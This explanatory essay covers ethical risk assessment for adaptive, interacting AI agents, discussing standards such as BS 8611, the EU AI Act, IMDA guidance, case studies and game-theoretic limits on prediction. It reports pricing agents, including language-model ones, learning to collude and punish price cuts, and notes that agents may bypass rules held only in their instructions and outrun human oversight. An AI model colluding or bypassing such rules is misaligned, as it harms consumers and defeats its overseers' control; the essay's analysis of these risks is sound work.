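# Ethical risk assessment for adaptive multi-agent AI systems: predictability, controllability and accountability

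## What ethical risk assessment is, and why adaptive, interacting agents are a hard case

An ethical risk assessment is a structured study of the moral harm a technology could do. Assessors ask what could go wrong, how likely and severe the harm would be, what would reduce it, and who is accountable for it if it happens. They ask these questions before a system goes into use and again while it runs. The method assumes that someone can foresee, at least roughly, what the system will do.

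That assumption holds less well for AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, and even less well for groups of them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a simple example. A firm has one agent that handles complaints and can grant refunds to settle them fast, and another that protects revenue and stops any refund over a set amount. Suppose a customer reports a broken washing machine. The support agent offers 600 euros, and the revenue agent cancels the payment overnight. The customer, who has already ordered a replacement, complains again and gets the same offer. Both agents worked as intended, and a tester who examined either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

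An assessment has to determine whether anyone could have foreseen this (predictability), whether someone could have stopped it in time (controllability), and who owes the customer an explanation or the money (accountability).

An ethical hazard is a potential source of moral harm, such as the clash between the two agents. Moral harm includes physical injury and psychological, social and environmental harm. This broad definition draws heavily on BS 8611, a British standard for robots. Ethical risk combines the likelihood of such harm with its severity. The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, defines risk by the same two parts (European Commission, *Article 3*). A harm can be likely without being severe, or severe without being likely. For example, broken refund offers might be frequent and mild, while a leak of customers' bank details through the same agent would be rare and serious.

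### What ethical risk adds to safety risk

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at Australia's national science agency, define ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder in an AI system fails in an ethical responsibility towards another stakeholder, where a stakeholder is anyone who affects the system or is affected by it. In their view, assessing only the likelihood and severity of harm, as a safety engineer could, would miss cases where people wrong others without harming them. For example, someone who drives recklessly through a town and hits nobody has still wronged the people on the pavement.

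That definition depends on viewing AI as a sociotechnical system, which includes hardware and software, people, and the institutions that govern use, such as laws, professional codes and hospital procedures. AI adds two components that older technologies lack. The artificial agent is the software while it operates, and the "technical norms" are the rules inside it, which a developer wrote or the system derived from data. Duties exist only between the people. Douglas and colleagues assume that software has no moral agency, but acknowledge that philosophers still dispute this.

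One of their examples is an AI system that designs an attachment for a surgical robot, made for one patient and one operation. Eight groups have a stake in it, from the radiologist whose scan the system uses to the college that certifies the surgeon. The surgeon should inspect the attachment before the operation. On the duties view, a surgeon who skips the inspection has wronged the patient even if the attachment is sound, and an injury log would not record that wrong.

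Their other example is a robotaxi service, where safety figures don't show who decides about a given risk, who gains from it and who bears it. A passenger chose to get in, and the developer is accountable to them. A pedestrian on the same street made no such choice and can't keep the car off the road except by campaigning for a ban. Even if both face the same chance of injury, Douglas and colleagues describe the pedestrian's position as one of domination, a term from republican political theory for being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. That power would be less arbitrary if there were effective rules that both sides knew about and the developer had to account for its decisions.

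The account provides no scale for ranking hazards, so an assessor with forty hazards and money to treat ten still needs likelihood and severity to choose among them. It also assumes that someone can identify the decision-maker for each risk. It is perhaps most useful for finding hazards that a list of injuries would leave out. In the refund case, for example, the firm makes the decisions and keeps the money, while the customer carries the risk. Withdrawing the offer wrongs the customer even if the firm eventually pays.

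### Agents that interact and adapt

IMDA notes that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is, but most descriptions include a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps, with some independence from people. Many recent agents run on large language models and use software tools to take actions such as writing to a database or making a payment. Robots and trading algorithms can be agents too.

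A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether they have one owner or several. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of such systems by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal can miscoordinate, while those with different goals can come into conflict, as the refund agents do. Agents that are supposed to compete, such as rivals in a market, can collude.

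Agents can miscoordinate even when they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles in simulated traffic. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on a convention, taken from India, of pulling over to the left. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, now obsolete, and the experimenters created the clash deliberately, so the figures don't indicate how often this would happen on a real road. The experiment does show a real mechanism, though. Each model had learned a good rule, but learning it made the pair perform worse together. This effect is related to emergent behaviour, but simpler. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that testers cannot easily predict by examining its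 parts separately.

A system is adaptive if its behaviour changes after deployment. The EU's legal definition of an AI system says that it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never changes can still count as AI. Adaptation happens in at least three ways, which differ in how much information they give an assessor.

Learning changes the model itself by shifting the numerical parameters that determine its output. The firm might, for example, retrain its support agent every month on complaints that ended well. Retraining in batches lets the firm test each new version before it replaces the old one, whereas a model that learns continuously keeps changing while in use, with no pause for testing.

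Memory and context can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. An agent may store notes from earlier conversations, or read a document in the middle of a task, and act differently as a result. For example, if the support agent records that refunds under 200 euros always go through, it might start splitting large refunds into small ones. The version number on the assessor's form would still be correct, because nobody retrained the model.

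An agent can react to other agents without any lasting change in itself. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at different organisations that observe one another's prices and converge on higher ones without being instructed to collude. An assessor who inspects one of these agents may see only a sensible policy of following the market. The example is also a problem for the duties view, because each firm made a decision only about its own agent, not about the general level of prices. Updates by a model's provider can set off any of this again, since a small change in one agent's behaviour changes the environment for all the others.

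### Terms that are easy to confuse

Predictability is how well someone with stated information can foresee what a system will do, at a stated level of detail. For example, the firm's finance director may be able to forecast next month's refunds to within a few per cent but have no idea what the agent will offer the next caller. Reliability is how consistently a system achieves its intended result, whether or not anybody foresaw the steps. A rule that refuses every refund above 200 euros is completely predictable, but it fails every customer with a valid larger claim. An agent that settles nearly all complaints in ways no one expected is reliable and hard to predict. Similarly, a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy as separate risks. A high success rate in testing is therefore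 evidence of reliability, but an assessor can learn little from it about what the agent does when it fails.

Controllability is the ability of a person or an external system to observe a system's state and change it in time. Human oversight is the arrangements people use to monitor, approve, override or stop a system. Either can exist without the other. For example, an employee who watches the refund log has very little control if each payment clears in a second, before it can be cancelled. An automatic spending cap provides control even when nobody is watching.

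IMDA warns that agents act too fast for oversight to reliably catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Asking people to approve every step is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal-assistant agents, is to build human approval into the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its written instructions.

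Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain what happened and face consequences. Douglas and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the explanation alone, which makes it easier to distinguish from blame. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, they argue, the developer has to explain why, but it is blameworthy only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances of the accident and failed to make proper use of effective means of reducing the risk. Moral liability, a duty to make amends, follows from blame. Legal liability, a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, depends on the law and need not match moral blame.

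The foresight condition links accountability to predictability. The harder it was to foresee what a group of agents would do, the weaker the case for blaming anyone, but the duty to explain does not change. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when harm has occurred and no one seems to meet the conditions for blame.

### The EU AI Act, and what is binding

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, requires transparency about others, and imposes heavy duties for systems in a "high-risk" category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two routes into that category. One is for AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product must pass a third-party assessment. The other is for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas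 such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement. Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the party that uses the system in its own operations. A firm that builds its own refund agent would be both. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, chiefly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The bans, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models already apply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

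It is less clear how well this structure fits groups of agents. The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The law firms Pinsent Masons and Arthur Cox report that the Commission's draft would have providers classify a complex or agentic system as a whole, so that a firm could not avoid the high-risk category by splitting it into harmless-looking parts. That works when one firm is responsible for all the parts, but rival firms' pricing agents have no common provider. The refund agents are probably not high-risk, since retail complaints are not among the listed areas, so the firm could harm many customers without having to carry out a high-risk assessment under the Act.

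The AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation are law, and lawmakers have now made the Machinery Regulation the main source of rules for AI in machines. BS 8611 and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns during design, are voluntary. Harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies, are also voluntary, but authorities presume that a system that follows one meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Codes of practice under the Act carry no such presumption. IMDA's framework is voluntary guidance. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems, which it published in draft for consultation in May 2026, are also guidance. Even a final version would not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

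## How an ethical risk assessment is carried out

Ethical risk assessment takes its procedure from safety engineering and applies it to a wider range of harms. In *RoboTed*, the roboticists Winfield and Winkle (2020) describe three stages: finding the hazards, judging how likely and how acceptable the harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. They add that the idea is not entirely new, since research ethics committees do essentially the same thing. In a full assessment, the assessors also decide at the start what they are assessing, and at the end they check their measures and record the risk that remains. Every step requires some knowledge of how the system will behave.

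### The steps, and what each one assumes

The assessors begin by defining the scope, which covers what the system is, what it is for, where it will run and who will use it. The firm with the refund agents, for example, must decide whether to assess the support agent, both agents, or both agents plus the language model that another company supplies and updates. If it assesses only the support agent, it will probably miss the overnight cancellations. In setting a scope, assessors assume that the system's boundary and purpose will stay the same, but an agent that can connect itself to new tools may soon change both.

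Next, the assessors list the stakeholders. The refund agents affect customers, call-centre staff and the shop that has just sold someone a replacement washing machine. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition of an international guide to managing AI risk, warns that this group can be larger than first foreseen and include outsiders nobody had considered. The quality of the list depends on how well the assessors predict where the system's effects will spread.

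Assessors can identify hazards by working through an existing list or holding a structured discussion. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a discussion method that safety engineers already use. Participants take one function of a robot and apply seven guide words to it: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. For each word, they imagine that the function differs in that way from what the user expects, and consider what ethical hazards could follow.

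They tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot that watches its user for signs of loneliness and offers to set up a video call with a relative. The guide word "more" led them first to obvious hazards, such as a loss of privacy, and then to the less obvious one that people whom Ari wrongly judges to be lonely may start to doubt their own feelings. The group recorded eleven hazards for this one function, including two that are missing from BS 8611. However, the five participants had developed the method themselves, and they had time for only some of the guide words. Menon and Rainer (2025) found few other methods for identifying ethical hazards, so there is little to compare it with. Each guide word also describes a departure from an expected function, so assessors must be able to say what that function is, which is harder for an agent whose only instruction is to resolve complaints.

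The assessors then estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, often in words such as low, medium and high. Estimates of likelihood need evidence from past use or tests or, failing that, expert judgement. CEN-CENELEC's guide notes that historical information about AI can be limited. The problem is worse for adaptive systems, because an agent may have changed since the evidence about it was collected. If other agents react to the system, the likelihood of harm also depends on which agents it meets.

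BS 8611 follows machine safety practice in choosing measures, according to MachineBuilding.net's *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account in the trade press. Designers should remove a hazard through design where they can, and add safeguards where they can't. The refund firm could remove its conflict by giving both agents the same limit, or have an employee review the cancellations each morning. Both measures depend on the firm knowing what causes the harm. If the support agent later starts splitting large refunds into small ones, a shared limit on each payment will no longer work.

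Verification checks that the measures work. BS 8611 suggests six methods: trials with users, software checks, expert advice, compliance tests, a legal review, and a study of economic and social effects. Assessors need a precise ethical specification to test against, which may be hard to obtain, according to the standard, and results may differ between users. Assessors also have to assume that the version they test is the one people will encounter. The standard also suggests a separate "ethical verification system", which relies less on this assumption because it monitors the robot's actions while it runs. A robot could have several of these systems, perhaps one for privacy and one for environmental effects, but then someone must decide what happens when they conflict.

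Finally, the assessors record the remaining risk and who has accepted it. Under BS 8611, the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable and, as a general principle, no higher than if a human operator performed the same action. The human comparison makes sense for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, but it is of little use for a pricing agent that responds to thousands of rival prices every minute, because no person does that. The record describes the risk as it stood on the day someone signed it, and keeping it valid afterwards requires separate work.

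### BS 8611

Winfield and Winkle believe that the British Standards Institution's *BS 8611:2016* (2016) was almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The institution (BSI) replaced it in March 2023 with *BS 8611:2023* (2023). Updates to the first table and two clauses should help users identify ethical risks.

The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of trust, infringements of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. A table gives the risk from each hazard, a way to reduce it and a way to check the result. One hazard is that a robot places inappropriate trust in a human, who might then control it badly or maliciously. The advice is to model appropriate human control and to design the robot so that it can reach a safe state.

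BS 8611 is guidance, and its foreword rules out any claim of compliance. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) classes it as a guideline, a type of standard that requires no specific course of action. A manufacturer can therefore say it consulted BS 8611, but a buyer can't treat that statement as a certificate. BSI's proposal for the revised edition, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, also cautions that the suggested measures may not be sufficient in every scenario.

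The standard sorts what robots learn into three classes (environmental, performance enhancement and strategy) and notes that robots which start out identical may come to act differently and pose different risks. Designers and operators should therefore be able to identify such changes in each robot. A care home could then tell which of its robots had changed, but not what they would do next. The 2016 edition does not cover autonomous systems without a body, such as trading algorithms and the refund agents.

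### A robot teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle demonstrated the procedure on RoboTed, an imaginary toy teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet connection to a chatbot. It recognises its owner, tells stories and sings, and has a child-minder mode in which parents can watch, listen and speak through the bear. The assessment identified 13 hazards, each rated high, medium or low.

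Four hazards received a high rating. The first was that parents might come to rely on the child-minder mode, which Winfield and Winkle considered serious enough to recommend removing the mode. The second was that the child might not know which mode the bear was in, so she might tell it a secret while her parents were listening, or something she wanted them to know when nobody was. The proposed remedy was for the bear to use its synthetic voice only when operating by itself, and the parents' own voices otherwise. The third was weak security, which called for strong encryption. The fourth was the lack of a data log, which would make an accident very hard to investigate. Winfield and Winkle proposed a secure recorder, or "ethical black box", that would keep the last few hours of data inside the toy. The recorder would help only if someone examined it, and Winfield and Studley point out that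 no agency is responsible for investigating accidents with robots in private homes.

Medium-rated hazards led to design changes too. To discourage obsessive play, the bear could say that it needs to sleep. The chatbot should never produce phrases such as "I like you", to avoid giving the impression that it has feelings. The makers could also replace a plastic skeleton with a wooden one and publish a repair manual.

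These measures affect one another, but the assessment lists them one by one. A bear that needs to sleep appears to have needs, which could encourage the belief that the rule about language is meant to prevent. A recorder conflicts with the advice to delete a child's data immediately, although local storage reduces the problem. Removing the child-minder mode would end the confusion between modes and make the rule about voices unnecessary. An assessor might have noticed these interactions if the table of results had a column for the risk that remains after each measure. The rule about language also assumes that the toy's designers control what the chatbot says. That assumption is weaker today, because the chatbot might be another company's language model and could change with any update.

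*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, then assesses a real toy, Purrble. It is a plush animal with a racing heartbeat that slows when a child strokes it, which is meant to calm the child too. Purrble is about as predictable as a robot can be, because its software never changes, it has no network connection, and its "AI" is a counter that, for example, adds one point for a touch on the back and subtracts 20 if the toy is upside down.

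The assessors still found 12 hazards, most of which concerned people's relationships and feelings. A child might become anxious if the toy was lost, or other people might treat it as a sign of mental health problems. The assessors rated the hazard of Purrble disturbing relationships at home as low, medium and high, because the rating depended on the family. They also expected some risks to grow as more people bought the toy, even if the toy stayed the same. So even an assessor who knows exactly what a machine will do may be unable to predict its effects on people.

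### Four robots at a rescue training site

*The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (Trusilo and Burri, 2021) applies a more formal scheme to working prototypes. Burri and other researchers had created the scheme in 2017 for robots used in disaster relief, law enforcement and war. In July 2020, Trusilo and Burri observed four robots during an exercise at a search-and-rescue training site, then interviewed each team's leader. The robots were ANYmal, a four-legged explorer; Mobula, an aircraft that intercepts drones with a net gun; Armano, a 13-tonne excavator; and RAD Copter, which searches buildings for radioactive material.

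The scheme starts with a test of whether the machine is a robot, meaning that it can sense, compute, communicate and act on its surroundings. The assessors then rate its autonomy as low, medium or high on five dimensions:

- autarchy, or self-sufficiency
- independence from human control
- ability to interact with the environment
- capacity to learn
- mobility

A single high rating is enough for a robot to need a full assessment, so one that learns a great deal would qualify even if it never moved. A robot with five low ratings is out of scope. Assessors decide the cases in between individually.

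A full assessment has 29 criteria, or 37 if the robot has a capability whose primary function is to cause harm. Only Mobula needed the extra eight, because it has a net gun. Each criterion receives a weight of low, medium or high for its relevance to the robot, and a rating of green, amber, red or grey. Under "physical safeguards", for example, the weight increases with the number of moving parts and the energy of their movements. The rating is red if a lack of safeguards creates a clear risk that the robot will harm its operators.

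ANYmal was the most advanced of the four. It can explore unknown ground for about an hour without human input. It can adapt its behaviour from experience during training, but it does not learn during operation. It belonged to CERBERUS, a team of walking and flying robots that later won a $2 million prize in an underground search competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency.

ANYmal's developers had not considered cybersecurity or appearance, and neither had the other three teams. The robot's wireless link had no encryption, because nobody was likely to attack it during a contest. Appearance matters because someone trapped under rubble in near-darkness could be meeting a robot for the first time. ANYmal received a red rating with medium weight for misuse prevention, since nothing in its design would stop an army from using it to search tunnels for enemy fighters. It received amber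 on the related criterion of dual use, because the team had not addressed the issue but also had not designed the robot to make adding weapons easy.

The criterion most relevant to interacting agents is "emergent properties". Its core question is whether "system-to-system interaction" can "yield unexpected or emergent properties". For ANYmal the answer was yes, because it shared its maps with other robots, and Trusilo and Burri flagged this as a possible concern for real rescues. Developers can learn from the rating that they should expect surprises, but not what the surprises would be or how much harm they could do. This becomes more of a problem with swarms of many robots.

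Trusilo and Burri discuss several limits of their scheme. The results apply to one robot at one time, and changing the robot's parts can make them obsolete. For example, adding a weapon under human control to an autonomous aircraft changes the ethical issues without changing any autonomous function. The fixed list of criteria may miss a hazard, and the engineers may not think to mention it. All four robots were early prototypes, and no stage of their development required an ethical evaluation. All four could cause harm if misused, so it may be better to apply all 37 criteria every time. The scheme also doesn't suit pure software or systems of systems, even though ANYmal was part of a system of systems.

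The results are also limited because the weight measures how relevant a criterion is, not how likely the harm is. A red rating with medium weight therefore isn't an estimate of risk in the usual sense. Trusilo and Burri plan to change the weights to better reflect probability.

### Other standards and the AI Act

The procedure in IEEE 7000-2021 starts from values instead of hazards. A development team studies the context of use, identifies the values that matter to stakeholders, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design.

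ISO/IEC 23894, the guide that CEN-CENELEC adopted, extends a general standard for managing risk in organisations. It defines risk as a deviation, good or bad, from an organisation's objectives, so a customer's lost refund is a risk to the firm only if it affects those objectives. The guide partly compensates for this by recommending that organisations should also look for effects on fairness, privacy and human rights. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, its list of risk sources includes complex environments and the level of automation.

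ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals and societies. It covers intended and unintended uses, benefits and harms, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Nemko, a certification firm, describes the assessment as a continuing process in its summary, *ISO/IEC 42005*.

The AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms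 that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs.

| | Learning after release | Interaction with other systems |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Largely out of scope, since the process covers concept and development | Can come up in the study of context |
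| ISO/IEC 23894 | Yes; mentions continuous learning and systems that change on their own | In general terms, as more complex dependencies |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Indirectly, through monitoring after deployment | No separate clause; has one on the complexity of the deployment environment |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Indirectly, through regular review and data from use | Through foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems |
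| AI Act, Article 27 | Indirectly; deployers must update the assessment when its contents are out of date | Not mentioned |

Article 9 probably goes furthest in addressing interaction, but it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information for users. If harm arises from interaction between different firms' agents, each provider may be able to argue that the risk lies outside its assessment.

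### Objections and replies

One objection is that the scores are subjective. Winfield and Winkle accept this, and note that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as excessive trust. The published trials don't show how much this subjectivity matters, because none of them had two teams rate the same robot separately and compare results. The trials of EHAZOP, RoboTed and Purrble also relied on the researchers who were proposing or promoting the method, and two of Purrble's assessors had published the research behind the toy.

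Defenders reply that assessors can improve their judgements even if they can't make them objective. Winfield and colleagues recommend trials with users of different ages, genders and ethnicities, with psychologists or social scientists to interpret the responses. They say their own varied backgrounds helped them identify some of the Purrble hazards, such as trouble between siblings, that would have been hard to find from BS 8611 alone. Trusilo and Burri argue that the discussion may matter more than the score. The engineers they met knew little about policy on autonomous systems and were poorly placed to see how a rescue robot could be used in combat, so the interviews raised questions they might not have considered otherwise. These arguments support using assessment to improve a design, but they are less helpful to a regulator or hospital that has to compare two products by their scores.

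Different kinds of harm are also hard to rank on one scale. A table in Microsoft's *Harms modeling* lists physical damage, loss of dignity and manipulation in one column and rates the overall potential of each as low, moderate or high. In the RoboTed assessment, a battery fire, a child's belief that the bear has feelings for her and the use of unsustainable materials all receive a medium rating. Winfield and Winkle introduce these ratings as the likelihood of each risk, but they removed the child-minder function partly because its consequences were so great. Because each rating is a single letter, readers can't tell from it whether likelihood or severity led to a decision.

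Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to assess benefits and risks without putting them on a single scale. They start from the assurance case, a structured argument that engineers use to show that a system such as an aircraft is acceptably safe. In their version, the main claim is that using the system in a given setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that no affected group could reasonably object. Below it are claims that the system brings benefits, does no unjustified harm, respects human autonomy, and distributes benefits and risks fairly. Each claim needs its own evidence. The developer of a robotaxi, for example, has to explain why pedestrians should accept the arrangement, and can't simply subtract their injuries from the time passengers save.

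An assurance case makes disagreements easier to see, but people still have to settle them. Porter and colleagues say that their template should support human judgement rather than be applied mechanically. An assurance case also applies to a defined use in a defined environment, so assessors still need to know how the system will behave there.

The most important objection for multi-agent systems is that assessors usually examine one system at a time. Each refund agent would pass its own assessment. Within one firm, it is reasonable to reply that the method allows a wider scope. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consider the whole system and keep an inventory of all the AI they develop or use. Such an inventory would at least have put both refund agents on the same list. But the work grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and some failures require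 three or more agents.

An assessment may not be able to cover the interactions between different firms' agents. Trusilo and Burri spent considerable time and effort gaining access to four robots whose developers were willing to discuss them. A firm that wanted to assess how its pricing agent interacts with its rivals' agents would need similar access to those agents, and the rivals have little reason to grant it.

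## Why interacting agents are hard to predict

An assessor with full access to every agent in a system could still find it hard to forecast what the group will do. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead agents to miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude:

- information asymmetries: agents know different things and may have reasons to hide them
- network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, can change how the whole group behaves
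- selection pressures: training and competition can favour agents with undesirable traits
- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops
- commitment and trust: agents may be unable to make promises that others believe
- emergent agency: the group may have goals or abilities that no member has
- multi-agent security: groups of agents create new opportunities for attackers

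Some of these general causes of harm can have effects that anyone could have foreseen. Prediction becomes harder because of the number of combinations, the spread of errors, learning, and agents that share a model.

### The number of combinations

If an agent can take ten actions, a tester can try them all. Two such agents have 100 joint actions, and ten have ten billion, which would take about 27 years to test at a million a day. In general, n agents with k actions each have kⁿ joint actions at a single step, and each further step multiplies the number of possible sequences by kⁿ.

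Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) ran into this problem when they simulated games for *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Defining a game requires a payoff for each player under each combination of actions, which comes to 100 billion numbers for ten players with ten actions each. They therefore simulated small games and analysed large ones mathematically.

The number of possible combinations of actions matters most when agents affect one another and a few rare combinations are harmful, because a sample of tests can easily miss them. A system with many combinations can still be predictable. If ten agents have ten possible actions each and never affect one another, a tester can check each agent separately, which takes only 100 checks. Prediction is also easier if many combinations lead to the same result.

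### Errors that spread and grow

Agents that pass work to one another can also pass on mistakes. If ten agents work in a chain, each gets its own step right 98% of the time, and none catches an earlier mistake, the final result will be right about 82% of the time. An assessor can calculate this in advance. Amplification, where an error grows each time it goes round a loop, is harder to foresee because the growth depends on how the agents interact.

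Two booksellers on Amazon gave an unusually clear example in 2011. A researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies for sale, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he watched the prices for days and worked out each seller's pricing rule. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

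Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. When Eisen's laboratory found the listing, bordeebook's price must have been about $2,198,177. Two more rounds give $3,536,674, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Another eight give about $23.7 million, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97. Under the same two rules, it would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to get from there back to the peak.

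Each seller could have predicted how its own simple rule would respond to any price. Both rules also made some commercial sense. Eisen thinks profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings and perhaps didn't own the book, in which case it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. But the path of prices depended on the product of the two factors, growing without limit if it was above 1 and shrinking if it was below 1. Given profnath's factor, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have made prices rise.

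This system was predictable in principle. Eisen could forecast the prices to five significant figures because he had worked out both rules, whereas each seller probably knew only its own. To foresee the price spiral, an assessor examining either seller's software would have needed to ask what would happen if the rival's price depended on that seller's price. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the spiral even if nobody had foreseen it.

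### Agents that learn from one another

The booksellers' rules stayed the same throughout, but when agents learn, the best action for each one depends on what the others do, and the others are changing too. An agent's behaviour last month was therefore partly a response to rivals that have since changed.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied this problem in rock-paper-scissors. Two simulated players play repeatedly, and each gradually makes more use of the moves that have worked well. For the first player, the learning rule is:

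dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

Here xᵢ is how often the player chooses move i, and y is the opponent's current mix of moves. The term (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of move i against that mix, and x·Ay is the player's average payoff over all moves. The player therefore chooses a move more often if it does better than average and less often if it does worse. The opponent learns in the same way. The equations contain no randomness.

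In the ordinary game, where a tie pays nothing, the players' strategies cycled in regular patterns. Sato and colleagues then changed the game so that each tie paid a small amount to one player at the other's expense. With a win worth 1 and a tie payment of 0.25, learning was chaotic from three of the five starting points they reported, and with a payment of 0.5 it was chaotic from four.

Chaos means that small differences grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial measurement is slightly wrong, the error after time t is roughly the initial error multiplied by e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. In one of the chaotic cases λ was 0.049, so the error doubled about every 14 units of the model's time. A measurement ten times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 47 units. Regular and chaotic paths also lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance which kind a starting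 point would produce.

This rules out detailed long-range forecasts, but other kinds of prediction remain possible. A forecaster can still predict what the players will do in the near future. Long-run averages were also predictable in this game, because each player's average payoff was the same as at the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each move a third of the time. Payoffs on any single step could be much further from the average than at the equilibrium. Hard limits also still apply when behaviour is chaotic. If software blocks every refund above 200 euros, the agents cannot issue one of 300, whatever they learn.

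Chaos can be harmful even on average. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a model in which agents with closely aligned interests still behave chaotically. They keep miscoordinating and use shared resources inefficiently, so their average results are worse than at equilibrium. An assessor who relies on averages therefore has to check that they are acceptable.

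Sanders and colleagues extended this line of work to games with many players and randomly chosen payoffs. Their players score each action by how well it would have done in the past, and gradually forget old results. When players forgot quickly, relative to how strongly they favoured high-scoring actions, their strategies tended to settle down. When they had long memories and competing interests, cycles and chaos were common. The range of conditions in which strategies reliably settled shrank as the number of players grew, approaching zero for very large numbers. Real markets don't have random payoffs, and language models mostly don't update themselves in this way while in use. The result is a reason not to assume that a large group of learning agents will settle down, but it doesn't show whether a particular group will.

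Learning agents can also settle into a stable pattern that harms people outside the group. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues as evidence that algorithms can collude. Calvano's team put simple trial-and-error learners in charge of prices in a simulated market with a few competing firms. The learners consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. They also punished price cuts, which nobody had programmed them to do. If one cut its price, the others responded with a period of low prices, and then all of them gradually raised their prices again.

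In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on large language models also reached prices above the competitive level. Small, apparently innocent changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A firm that checked those instructions for mentions of collusion would have found none. Testing an agent against a fixed list of rival prices would probably miss the problem too, since it depends on rivals responding to the agent's prices.

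### Agents that share a model

Many firms use language models from the same few suppliers, so agents with different owners may have the same weaknesses. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it, and each overlooks 5% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss an error one time in 400. But if they are copies of one model and tend to overlook the same errors, both could miss one up to one time in 20, and an assessor who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by up to a factor of 20.

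Agents can also cause problems by making the same reasonable choice at the same time. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to service A or service B. An old report gave A's capacity as zero, but a newer record that all nine could read showed that A had just completed a job. The agents didn't know that A could complete six jobs and B two. They had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices.

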